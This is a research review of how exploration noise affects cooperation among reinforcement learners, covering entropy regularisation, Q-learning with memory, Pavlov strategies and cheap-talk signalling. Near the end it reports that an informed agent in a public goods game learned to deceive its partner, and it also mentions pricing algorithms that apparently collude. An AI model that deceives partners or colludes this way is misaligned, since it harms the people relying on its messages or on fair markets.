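A learner's exploration rate usually changes during training. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, used the equation of Tuyls and colleagues to study what happens when agents explore more for a while and then stop. The equation's rest points are quantal response equilibria, in which each agent applies the Boltzmann rule to the true values of its actions, given what the other agent does.

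One of their examples is a stag hunt. Two stag hunters earn 3 each and two hare hunters earn 1.5 each. If the hunters choose differently, the hare hunter earns 2 and the stag hunter earns nothing. Suppose both agents start out hunting stag and η gradually rises. At η = 0.36 they still hunt stag more than 80 per cent of the time. Slightly above that value, the stag equilibrium disappears, because each agent's lapses make stag a worse choice for the other. The agents move to the only equilibrium left, where they hunt stag about 2 per cent of the time. When η falls back to zero they keep hunting hare, so a temporary increase in exploration has permanently halved their payoffs.

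Exploration can also move agents from a poor equilibrium to a better one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any number M, there are games in which a period of exploration multiplies every agent's long-run payoff by at least M, and others in which it divides every agent's payoff by at least M. This holds even if only one agent explores.

In games like the stag hunt, exploration favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the better choice for an agent with no idea what its partner will do. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which exploration never stops. Two agents earn 4 each if they hunt stag together, a lone stag hunter earns 1, and hunting hare always earns 3. One agent at a time revises its action by the Boltzmann rule. At η = 0.1, both hunt hare 99.995 per cent of the time, although they would earn more by hunting stag together. Populations with few messages also favoured the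 safer option in Vyrastekova's study, where the noise came from rare mistakes.

A single donation game has only one equilibrium, so exploration can't select a cooperative one unless something else in the situation creates it.

### Preferences that fade

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of what exploration does in such cases, in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. They study actor-critic learning, in which one part of the agent, the critic, estimates what each action is worth and another, the actor, adjusts the policy. Entropy regularisation of strength η keeps the policy random. They assume that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so the actor always has accurate values and the problem of outdated estimates doesn't arise.

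With two actions, it helps to describe the policy by the agent's preference for cooperation, z = ln(x/(1 − x)). A preference of 0 means cooperating half the time, and a preference of −2 means cooperating 12 per cent of the time. Let D be the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. The policy then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(D − ηz)

A small change in x changes z by 1/(x(1 − x)) times as much, so the factor in front cancels:

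dz/dt = D − ηz

The agent's preference, z, grows with the current advantage of cooperating, D, and decays at rate η. If D stays constant, z settles at D/η. If D changes, the influence of earlier advantages fades over a time of about 1/η.

For example, suppose defection is better by 1 for 100 units of time, and then cooperation becomes better by 1. An agent that starts indifferent and doesn't explore builds up a preference of −100 before the change, so it needs another 100 units to become indifferent again. At η = 0.5, the preference never goes below −2, and the agent becomes indifferent 1.4 units after the change. In one simulation, Geng and colleagues set the actor's learning rate to one ten-millionth, which makes each unit ten million interactions long.

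The same equation shows when an interior equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability, is stable. A small shift in the agents' preferences away from the equilibrium changes their behaviour and therefore the value of each action, which may push their preferences further in the same direction. If this feedback alone would make the fastest-growing deviation grow at rate λ, exploration reduces the rate to λ − η, so the equilibrium is stable if η is greater than λ. Formally, λ is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how D responds to z.

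Geng and colleagues prove that without exploration, no interior equilibrium can attract all nearby policies. They illustrate this with matching pennies in an environment that switches between two states. One player wins when the coins match in the first state and when they differ in the second. With γ = 0.95 and no exploration, learning was chaotic. With exploration at η = 0.1, all ten sampled starting policies converged to choosing heads half the time. Exploration made learning stable, but the players could not gain by cooperating because their payoffs always add up to the same total.

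### One encounter, with and without messages

In a single donation game, D is −c whatever the partner does. Setting dz/dt to zero gives z = −c/η, so each agent cooperates with probability

x = 1/(1 + e^(c/η))

With c = 1, the equilibrium level of cooperation is 0.12 at η = 0.5 and 0.34 at η = 1.5. It approaches one half as η grows but never exceeds it, so the agents mostly defect. The equilibrium is stable for every positive η because D doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour, so no feedback can destabilise it.

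Exploration even speeds up the loss of existing cooperation. Without exploration, an agent that starts out cooperating 99 per cent of the time takes 4.6 units of time to fall to 50 per cent. At η = 0.5 it takes 2.4 units, because the agent also forgets its preference for cooperation.

The model of Geng and colleagues has no messages, but the one-shot calculation extends easily to cheap talk without a reasoning cost. If agents learn a separate action for each pair of messages, they face the same donation game after every pair, so at η = 0.5 they cooperate with probability 0.12 whichever messages were sent. Messages then don't affect the partner's action, so agents send them at random.

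The result changes if the entropy bonus applies to whole strategies, such as "signal, then cooperate only with signallers". Cooperating in response to a message incurs the cost c only when that message arrives, so it lowers a player's payoff by c/2 on average when two messages are equally common. The probability of cooperating after a given message then rises to 0.27. A rarer message would get more cooperation, which would attract senders until both messages were equally common. Abolhasani and colleagues found a similar advantage for rare signals in their simulations. Cooperation still stays below one half because cooperating after either message lowers the player's own payoff.

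The limit of one half arises because the bonus, as Geng and colleagues note, is equivalent to penalising departures from a uniformly random policy. They add that developers of language models often penalise departures from an earlier version of the model instead. If that earlier version cooperates 90 per cent of the time, the same equation with c = 1 and η = 1.5 gives 82 per cent cooperation, most of which comes from the earlier version.

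### When defection damages a shared environment

Geng and colleagues also study a Prisoner's Dilemma with environmental feedback. Two agents play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 while their environment is prosperous. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing, whatever they do, until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 in each step. With γ = 0.9, the agents give future payoffs considerable weight.

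The value of cooperating relative to defecting is now

D = −c + γy(V_A − V_B)

where y is the probability that the partner cooperates, and V_A and V_B are the values of being in the prosperous and degraded states. If the partner always defects, cooperating can't save the environment and D is −1. If both agents always cooperate, D is about 24. With equal policies, cooperation becomes the better choice once both cooperate more than 48 per cent of the time.

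The next table compares this game with a single encounter. The percentages for the game with feedback are the stable equilibria of the model.

| η | Cooperation in a single encounter | Cooperation with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | 34% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 42% | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 45% | 51% |

Geng and colleagues found that about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation when η = 0.5. An unstable equilibrium near 47 per cent separates the two outcomes. Feedback would make deviations from this equilibrium grow at a rate of 1.2, well above η, but would make deviations from the 13 per cent equilibrium grow at a rate of only 0.1.

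At η = 1.5, every interior starting policy led to cooperation. Exploration pulls the agents towards choosing at random, and so cooperating half the time, which is just above the 48 per cent at which cooperation becomes the better choice. The incentive to protect the environment then increases cooperation further. The equilibrium in which agents mostly defect disappears at an η of about 0.9.

Stronger exploration undermines cooperation because it also weakens the agents' preference for cooperating. At η = 5.5 they cooperate 51 per cent of the time. Because a defection by either agent degrades the environment, it is degraded about 94 per cent of the time, and the average payoff per step is about 0.13, compared with 4 under full cooperation.

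The benefit of exploration also depends on how much the agents value the future. At γ = 0.5, cooperating is better than defecting only if both agents cooperate more than 64 per cent of the time. Random choice no longer produces that much cooperation, so an equilibrium with less than 50 per cent cooperation exists at every η. In this game, exploration can move learners out of defection only if cooperating would already be the better choice between agents who choose at random. Geng and colleagues say that exploration gives cooperation no payoff advantage, and that the incentive to cooperate has to come from elsewhere.

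### Where the analogy with mutation fails

Mathematical similarity can hide differences in what the noise actually does to an agent.

| Noise | What changes | How long it lasts | Do learners update on it? | Is there a population? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | a player's whole strategy, including its message and responses | until the player next updates | others can copy it if it earns more | yes |
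| Epsilon-greedy exploration | one action | one choice, though the lesson may last | yes, both the agent and its partner | not needed |
| Entropy regularisation | the probabilities of all actions | as long as η stays positive; each random choice lasts one step | yes | only by analogy, with actions as types |
| Trembles | one action | one choice | no, in the standard models | in evolutionary models, but not in Selten's |

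The likeness Song and colleagues see between mutation and epsilon-greedy exploration depends most on how long the noise lasts. A mutant conditional cooperator on their grid lasts about one time step on average, long enough for a neighbour to copy it. An epsilon-greedy agent that signals at random once may well defect immediately afterwards, so it is much less likely to try a complete handshake.

The equation for entropy regularisation is closer to mutation, but the regularisation applies to whatever the designer defines as an action. Geng and colleagues warn that making small actions more random may not lead an agent to try more coherent behaviours, and may disrupt those it already has. For example, a language model negotiating a deal has to choose many words in a row to make one honest offer. After training, randomness in its word choice is closer to a tremble than to mutation, because the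 model doesn't learn from the result.

The result most likely to carry over from evolution to learning is that defection keeps the higher payoff in a single encounter with no reasoning cost, whether the noise comes from trembles, mutation or entropy regularisation. Any cooperation that remains comes from the noise itself. In both fields, noise also tends to favour the safer equilibrium in a stag hunt, and it can free a group from mutual defection if something else makes cooperation worthwhile, such as clusters on a grid or an environment that defection would ruin.

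The spatial optimum near μ = 0.001 is much less likely to carry over. It depends on how long a successful cluster takes to appear and spread by copying, and two agents learning from their own rewards have neither clusters nor copying. It also can't be converted into a value of η, because μ is a probability per update while η has the same units as the payoffs. Doubling every payoff would require doubling η to keep the policy unchanged. A population of learning agents on a network might have its own optimum, but its designers would have to find it by experiment with the learning rule they intend to use.

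## Q-learning agents that explore but cannot talk

Several studies have tested pairs of Q-learners that meet repeatedly and send no messages. This isolates the effect of exploration, which the 2026 cheap-talk simulations could not do. All of these studies use epsilon-greedy exploration as the noise, but they differ in what else supports cooperation, which may be memory of the last round, an environment that responds to behaviour, or errors in the learners' own estimates.

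A Q-learner with one round of memory distinguishes four situations, one for each combination of moves in the previous round. It keeps a separate estimate of long-run value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. When the action leads to situation s′, the learner updates that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[payoff + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and "max" is the estimate for the better action in the new situation. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.8, and both this estimate and the one being updated are 10. A payoff of 4 makes the target 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, so the updated estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (12 − 10) = 10.2.

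### Cooperation by mistake

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* explains how even learners with no memory of the last round can cooperate for long periods. While both learners prefer to cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and gets a higher payoff, so its estimate of the value of defection slowly rises. Eventually one learner switches to defection, and the other soon follows because cooperating with a defector gives a low payoff. Mutual defection then quickly lowers both learners' estimates for defection. They rarely try cooperation during this phase, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both cooperated. Cooperation soon has the higher estimate again, and both return to it.

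More exploration ends the cycle because the learners discover sooner that cooperating with a defector is a bad idea. For two learners with identical starting estimates, the paper shows that the cycle can survive only if ε is below a threshold. In a donation game with benefit b and cost c, the threshold is 1 − √(c/b). This is 0.67 in the paper's main example, where b is nine times c, and 0.42 when b = 3 and c = 1.

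*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the one on entropy regularisation, derives the same threshold for any donation game and gives a formula for the fraction of time that cooperation is the preferred action. With b = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives these values.

| ε | Time for which learners prefer cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% |
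| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| above 0.42 | none |

The discount factor γ doesn't appear in the formula, so this cooperation doesn't depend on how much the learners value future rewards. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every ε, and learners go straight to it if their initial estimates for cooperation are too low.

The cause is that learners update their estimates for the two actions at different rates. According to the 2022 paper, learners learn to defect if they also work out what the other action would have earned and update both estimates equally. Geng and colleagues therefore treat the cycle as a product of biased estimates and look for situations where cooperating is more profitable.

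### Pavlov

One round of memory can create such a situation. The Pavlov rule, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, repeats the last action after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player following this rule cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

Suppose Alice and Bob both play Pavlov, with b = 3 and c = 1, and Alice defects by accident while Bob cooperates. She gets 3 and he gets −1. Alice defects again because her payoff was high, and Bob switches to defection because his was low, so both defect and get 0. Both then switch to cooperation, without needing to know who made the mistake. At ε = 0.1, two Pavlov players both cooperate in about 82 per cent of rounds, whereas two tit-for-tat players would do so in 25 per cent in the long run.

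For Pavlov to last among learners, cooperating after matching moves must be worth more than defecting. It lowers the player's payoff by c now, but raises the probability that the moves match again by 1 − ε. Starting the next round with matching moves is worth (1 − ε)b − c more than starting it with different ones, because the partner is then more likely to cooperate but the player also has to. Pavlov is therefore an equilibrium if

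γ(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)b − c] > c

Without exploration, the condition is that γ exceeds the dilemma strength, c/(b − c). Exploration makes the condition stricter because the partner's cooperation is less reliable and the player's own move has less influence on whether the next round begins well.

Geng and colleagues also examine other rules. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every ε and γ. Once agents explore, grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, is an equilibrium only for a limited range of γ, which is 0.23 to 0.89 when b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.1. More patient learners would abandon the rule after cooperation broke down, because they would do better to keep cooperating until the partner happened to cooperate at random. Tit-for-tat is never an equilibrium, because a learner facing it has the same incentive in all four situations and so does better to always cooperate or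 always defect, depending on γ.

### From defection to Pavlov

An equilibrium is of little use if learners never reach it. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025; first circulated in 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov in self-play, where both players use and update the same set of estimates.

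Learning Pavlov in this way requires optimistic starting estimates, higher than the learners' current behaviour would justify. At first both players defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true, low value. Once it drops below the untested estimate for cooperating, the players start to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. This alternation lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation. Once that estimate falls below the one for cooperating, the players also cooperate after mutual cooperation and have learned Pavlov.

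Without exploration the route is easy, because two copies with the same estimates always make the same move and never find out what happens when one cooperates and the other defects. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners that explore still reach Pavlov or the alternating rule with high probability if α and ε are small enough.

Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 steps for each combination of α and ε. Cooperation was most likely when both rates were small, and it never appeared at the highest exploration rate, 0.2. They define ε as the chance of taking the less valued action, so this rate corresponds to 0.4 here. They say cooperation failed because Pavlov is no longer stable at that rate. But their game is equivalent to a donation game with b = 1.8 and c = 0.2, and at their γ of 0.6 the stability condition above holds until ε, as defined here, reaches about 0.51. Exploration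 may instead have corrected the optimistic estimates before they could lead the learners to Pavlov.

The paper names self-play as the main limitation of the proof. In earlier simulations it cites, separate learners kept changing strategy but played Pavlov most of the time.

### How long separate learners cooperate

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) mapped the conditions for cooperation between separate learners with one round of memory. Schaefer ran 100 games of a million rounds for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with ε fixed between 0.01 and 0.1. A pair counted as cooperative if its final strategies led it out of mutual defection and neither player was exploited more than half the time. Most such pairs played Pavlov, always cooperated, or alternated between mutual cooperation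 and mutual defection.

Cooperation appeared under narrower conditions than stochastic stability would imply. An outcome is stochastically stable if a system hit by random shocks still spends a substantial share of its time there as the shocks become vanishingly rare. Schaefer calculated how strongly the replicator dynamics pull a population towards grim trigger and how strongly they pull it towards constant defection. Stochastic stability favours cooperation when the ratio of the first pull to the second is greater than 1. Among the Q-learners, cooperative strategies began to spread only when the ratio reached about

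γ/(1 − γ) × K(α) × ε

where K(α) is a number fitted separately for each learning rate. At γ = 0.9 the first factor alone is 9, and the rest of the expression was usually greater than 1. For a given learning rate, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the required ratio ten times as large. Schaefer fitted this formula to the simulations and leaves its theoretical basis to later work. The learners started with optimistic estimates in the main runs. Pessimistic estimates lowered cooperation but left the boundary in roughly the same place.

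*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) offers an explanation of when cooperation prevails. A strategy in the model specifies a preferred move in each of the four situations, so each learner has 16 strategies and there are 256 possible pairs. With α and ε held constant, learners never settle on one pair for good, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure cooperation by the share of time learners spend in cooperative pairs. They measure the stability of an equilibrium separately, by how easily learners leave it.

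That happens when chance reverses the order of their estimates for two actions, which is more likely when the estimates are close. Under constant defection in the donation game, the gap between the estimates is c in every situation. Under Pavlov, the smallest gap is γ(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)b − c] − c. Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation will prevail when Pavlov's smallest gap is larger than defection's. In the donation game, this requires a discount factor twice the minimum at which Pavlov is an equilibrium. With b = 5 and c = 1, the two thresholds are as follows.

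| ε | Pavlov is an equilibrium if γ exceeds | Pavlov should outlast defection if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | impossible |

In the harsher game with b = 3 and c = 1, the second condition would hold only if γ were at least 1, even without exploration. Pavlov can still be an equilibrium in this game, but learners should defect more of the time.

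Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule's predictions in 13,680 settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds in each. They scored the rule on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome earns at most 0.5. For predicting whether both learners would defect in most rounds, it scored about 0.95, but for predicting whether both would cooperate in most rounds, it scored only 0.6 to 0.7. Near the boundary, on the side where the rule predicts cooperation, one learner often cooperated while the other defected, and each was exploited about equally often. The rule therefore shows when the learners stop defecting together in most rounds, but one may still often exploit the other.

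The main tests used values of ε and α between 0.1 and 0.2. At lower values, many pairs had not reached their long-run pattern even after 200 million rounds, and the rule became less accurate. For agents that explore rarely, the starting point may matter more than the long-run average.

### A changing environment

Learners can also sustain cooperation without remembering what their partner did, if defection makes future cooperation less valuable. In September 2026, Geng and colleagues analysed two learners that observe only whether their environment is productive (state A) or degraded (state B). A player who cooperates loses c in either state and gives the partner a benefit of b_A in state A or a smaller benefit, b_B, in state B. The next state is A if both players cooperate and B otherwise.

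Suppose both learners have come to cooperate in both states. Each still defects at random with probability ε/2. A player's own cooperation affects the next state only if the partner also cooperates, which has probability 1 − ε/2. The better state then raises the player's payoff only if the partner cooperates again, with the same probability. Cooperation in both states is therefore an equilibrium if

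γ(b_A − b_B)(2 − ε)²/4 > c

Without exploration, (2 − ε)²/4 equals 1. At ε = 0.2 it is 1.8²/4 = 0.81, so the benefit gap b_A − b_B must be 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23 times as large. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the required gap rises from 1.11 without exploration to 1.37 at ε = 0.2 and 1.98 at ε = 0.5. Pavlov is more sensitive to exploration. In the table above, its required γ rises by two thirds between almost no exploration and ε = 0.2.

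Exploration can also undermine defection, because when partners sometimes cooperate at random, a player who cooperates has some chance of restoring the productive state and benefiting from it. Constant defection is an equilibrium only while γε²(b_A − b_B) is less than 4c, so undermining it requires a lot of exploration or a very large benefit gap, b_A − b_B. With c = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the gap would have to exceed 17.8.

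### How learners escape from defection

Geng and colleagues also simulated learners that began by defecting in both states, with b_A = 5, b_B = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. The learners came to cooperate in both, although defection remained an equilibrium at every exploration rate they used. They stopped defecting because each update relied on a batch of only 64 experiences. An unrepresentative batch can make cooperation look better than defection for long enough that both learners change their behavior.

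Exploration causes much of this variation. If both learners always made their preferred move, a given action in a given state would always have the same result. The fluctuations are roughly proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, so smaller batches vary more. In a stag hunt with ε held at 0.1, learners that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when the batches were smaller.

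The same fluctuations can also move learners out of cooperation, so whether they help overall depends on which equilibrium is easier to leave. In that stag hunt, cooperation was risk-dominant, and the learners left defection more readily than cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma below Meylahn and Schäfer's threshold, defection should be harder to leave. Exploration helps learners find a cooperative equilibrium, but the more they explore once they are there, the less rewarding cooperation becomes.

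### Lowering exploration over time

An obvious remedy is to explore a lot at first and less later. Geng and colleagues reduced ε from 1 to 0.01 in most of their simulations. In one, a repeated donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, learners moved from defection to Pavlov. By the condition above, Pavlov becomes an equilibrium in that game only when ε falls below about 0.44. By Meylahn and Schäfer's rule, Pavlov should become harder to leave than defection at about 0.26. Exploration at the final rate of 0.01 then rarely disturbs Pavlov.

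A falling ε can also produce the mistaken kind of cooperation. For example, when b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, two memoryless learners with identical estimates who choose at random learn that defecting is worth 3 and cooperating is worth 2. If ε then drops suddenly to 0.01, both defect almost all the time, and their estimate for defecting falls towards 0.03. They rarely cooperate, so their estimate for cooperating stays near 2. Once the estimate for defecting drops below that, both switch to cooperation. The equations of Geng and colleagues imply that they will then prefer cooperation more than 99 per cent of the time, although each would still earn more by defecting. If ε falls slowly enough, the estimate for cooperating falls along with the estimate for defecting, and the learners continue to defect.

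Bertrand and colleagues deliberately use a similar effect. They suggest first training agents with completely random choices, as a practical way to get optimistic estimates. Their neural-network learner played 500 iterations against a random partner, then played itself while ε (in the convention used here) fell from 1 to 0.02. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

Economists who study pricing algorithms disagree about how to interpret such results. In many of their simulations exploration fades over time, and the algorithms often end up charging high prices. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin identify this fading exploration as a key cause and argue that apparent punishment of price cuts may be a by-product of learning. Meylahn and Schäfer add that algorithms in real markets probably have to keep exploring because demand and competitors change. Their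 own simulations show that cooperation can prevail without reducing ε if the payoffs and the discount factor are favourable enough.

A designer could distinguish the two kinds of cooperation by letting trained agents also update their estimates for the actions they didn't take. Memoryless learners would discover that defection earns a higher reward and stop cooperating. Pavlov learners should keep cooperating, because at a low enough ε it is the better choice for them.

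## Reinforcement learners that can send messages

A learning agent that can send messages can explore messages as well as actions. It may discover that a new message changes what its partner does, and partners may learn to respond differently to each message. Alexander (2015), in *Cheap talk, reinforcement learning, and the emergence of cooperation*, found that messages can lead a group of learners out of mutual defection, but only if the learners also forget old experience.

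### Forgetting and new signals

In every round, Alexander's agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their neighbours on a small network. An agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for being exploited. Subtracting 2 from each payoff gives a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The dilemma strength is therefore 1, far higher than in any of the network simulations by Song and colleagues.

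The agents follow the Roth-Erev rule, which gives each action a weight. An agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight, then adds the payoff to the chosen action's weight. If both weights are 10 and the agent defects and earns 2, its probability of defecting rises from 50 to 55 per cent. After long experience the weights are large, so the same payoff has much less effect. Without messages, agents on a ring, a wheel and a grid had practically stopped cooperating after 100,000 rounds.

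To add cheap talk, Alexander lets agents send a signal before each game. Agents choose signals by weight, as they do actions, and one option, with a fixed weight of 1, is to invent a new signal. The receiver keeps separate action weights for each signal it has heard, and these start equal. After the game, each agent adds its payoff to the weight of the signal it sent and to the weight of the action it took.

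This made almost no difference by itself. In 100 simulations on a ring of five agents, cooperation fell to about 5 per cent after 10,000 rounds. As in the learning equations, agents faced the same dilemma after every signal and learned to defect.

Alexander then made the agents forget by having them multiply their weights by 0.95 in every round and drop any signal whose weight falls below 0.01. Only the option to invent a signal keeps its full weight. Agents still moved quickly to defection at first, but then learned to cooperate. The same thing happened at different speeds on four networks of 6 to 16 agents, with 1,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds on each.

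| | Agents remember everything | Agents forget |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | defection | defection, very quickly |
| **Messages** | defection | defection at first, then cooperation |

Forgetting helps partly because it keeps agents inventing signals. Suppose an agent has two neighbours and earns 2 from each by mutual defection. If it remembers everything, its signals have a total weight of about 4,000 after 1,000 rounds, so it invents a signal about once in 4,000 messages, and less often after that. If it forgets 5 per cent per round, the total levels off near 80, so it keeps inventing a signal about once in 80 messages.

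New signals attract agents because no agent has yet learned to defect against them. A receiver cooperates half the time when it first gets a new signal, so a defector who sends one earns 3 on average, compared with 2 for sending a familiar signal. If both agents happen to cooperate, both become more likely to use the signal again and to cooperate after it.

Forgetting also makes old habits easier to change. Suppose an agent's weights after some signal are 1 for cooperating and 39 for defecting, and it doesn't hear that signal for 50 rounds. Both weights shrink by the same proportion, so it still cooperates with probability 2.5 per cent. But if it then cooperates and earns 3, that probability rises to 51 per cent, compared with only 9 per cent without forgetting.

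Alexander adds that a signal that brings mutual cooperation can build up more weight than one that brings mutual defection. With payoffs of 2 and 1, he puts the limits on these weights at roughly 40 and 20. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 from the earlier simulations, they would be 60 and 40. Adding 1 to every payoff reduces the relative advantage of cooperative signals under this learning rule, even though it doesn't change the game's incentives. Cooperation might therefore be sensitive to a choice of payoffs that game theorists usually treat as harmless.

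Entropy regularisation also makes old preferences fade, but fading alone did not produce cooperation here, since forgetful agents without messages defected. Alexander did not test whether cooperation would survive if agents stopped inventing signals. Defecting still gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating after every signal, so agents might gradually learn to defect if the set of signals were fixed. Averages over 1,000 runs also can't show whether cooperation in each group lasts or repeatedly collapses and recovers.

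### Learning to give advice

Economists have studied learning and cheap talk more closely in a game of advice that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two Q-learners play it. The sender sees one of six evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and sends one of six messages, which have no meaning at first. The receiver sees only the message and picks a number. The receiver wants to match the sender's number, while the sender wants the pick to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias.

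If the true number is 0.4 and the bias is 0.15, the sender wants the receiver to pick 0.55, so it would rather send the message for 0.6 than the one for 0.4. This exaggeration destroys the messages' precise meanings, but they can still roughly distinguish low numbers from high ones.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Senders revealed the exact number only when the bias was close to zero, and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners settled on the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

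When low numbers were more common than high ones, the receiver could end up with a lower payoff than if it had ignored every message, even though the messages were informative. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this.

Both learners used Boltzmann exploration, which faded during training. When it faded more slowly, more pairs reached an equilibrium, and their messages came closer to the most informative equilibrium. But the slowest schedule also lengthened training from about 200,000 interactions to 3.2 million, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra training. The sender and receiver always had the same schedule, so we can't tell from the simulations whose exploration mattered.

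Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) explain in *The Algorithmic Advantage* how a learning sender can escape from babbling. In their model, the receiver knows the sender's current policy and always gives the best response to it, so only the sender learns by trial and error.

Suppose there is no bias and the sender chooses its messages at random, so the receiver always picks 0.5. By chance, the sender begins to send one message slightly more often when the true number is 0.9. The receiver then picks a number slightly above 0.5 when it sees that message. This is better for the sender when the true number is 0.9 and worse when it is 0.1, so the sender learns to send the message more often for 0.9 and to use other messages for 0.1. The message comes to mean "high", and babbling ends.

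In simulations with 21 possible numbers, senders that began by babbling ended up with 98 to 99.5 per cent of the benefit of full honesty. None became fully honest, and even senders that started out fully honest didn't stay that way.

Exploration is one reason senders learn to exaggerate even though both sides want the same thing. Suppose the sender reports the true number 90 per cent of the time and sends a random message otherwise. On receiving the message for 0.9, the receiver should pick 0.86, to allow for the chance that the message was random. A sender that sees 0.9 can then do better by sending the message for 0.95, which leads the receiver to pick 0.905. In further simulations, reducing Boltzmann exploration very slowly to a very low level nearly always led to full honesty.

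Calvano and colleagues prove that communication can't settle on any equilibrium when the sender has a bias. In their simulations, senders kept using the message for a slightly higher number and the receiver kept adjusting, so the meanings of messages kept changing. Both sides still earned more than in the best equilibrium. Reducing exploration very slowly lowered the sender's payoff in these simulations. Condorelli and Furlan found that slower reductions helped even with a bias, perhaps because their receiver also had to learn.

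### Why a promise is different from advice

Babbling breaks down in the advice game because senders who have seen different numbers want different responses. Before a single donation game, honest and dishonest senders both want the other player to cooperate, so they would all switch to any message that began to bring more cooperation.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) studies a model of conflict in which some players always attack. It proves that free messages carry no information in any steady equilibrium of the model, for a similar reason.

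The advice studies show that learners can give meaning to arbitrary symbols without help from a designer. This could support cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents may have a reason to cooperate but need to agree on when. It could also help agents who don't know how much cooperation is worth, since one of them may have information that the other needs.

### Neural networks with a message channel

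Early work on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose the messages and actions, had little success with cheap talk between selfish agents. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), selfish agents failed to negotiate through arbitrary symbols, while agents that also valued their partner's reward succeeded. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes similar failures in social dilemmas that last many steps. One remedy, from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is to reward agents for messages that change what others do, without penalizing them for sending messages.

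*Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023) compares agents with and without a message channel. Each of two agents has four coins and either keeps them all or puts them all in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and splits it equally. The factor changes from one game to the next, and in the basic version both agents know it. At f = 1.5, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

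| Factor f | Better choice for each agent | Contributions without messages | Contributions with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | keep | 0% | 8% |
| 1.5 | keep | 2% | 32% |
| 2.5 | contribute | 100% | 93% |
| 3.5 | contribute | 100% | 95% |

The rise from 2 to 32 per cent may have occurred because adding the channel made it harder for agents to learn the best choice, not because talk promotes cooperation. Messages also increased contributions at f = 0.5, where contributing wastes coins, and reduced them at f = 2.5 and 3.5, where contributing is better for everyone. With three agents and f = 3.5, messages cut contributions from 95 to 33 per cent.

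The training method is another possible cause. Orzan and colleagues added one bonus for sending informative messages and another for responding to them. An agent that always defects can't earn the second bonus, because its actions never depend on the messages it receives. This bonus discourages unconditional defection, and the agents without a channel didn't receive it.

When both agents had only a noisy estimate of f, their messages reliably predicted their own later actions. If they also used a statistical model of that noise, messages raised contributions at f = 1.5 from 16 to 65 per cent. When only one agent knew f, it learned to deceive the other. At f = 1.5, the uninformed agent contributed 96 per cent of the time and the informed one 17 per cent, and the informed agent's actions did not match its messages. *Learning in public goods games* (2025), the journal version, reaches the same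 conclusions about equal and unequal uncertainty.

Orzan and colleagues measured the statistical association between messages and actions. Garrido-Merchán's standard for listening is stricter because it requires messages to cause a change in the listener's actions. Association alone can't establish this, because both agents may be responding to the same value of f. Silencing the channel in trained agents would test this more directly.

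The study also does not establish how long cooperation lasts. It reports what agents did over 500 rounds of training, but it did not test them afterwards with the randomness removed from their choices. It did not vary exploration either. The agents learn probabilities for messages and actions directly, and those probabilities determine how much they explore.

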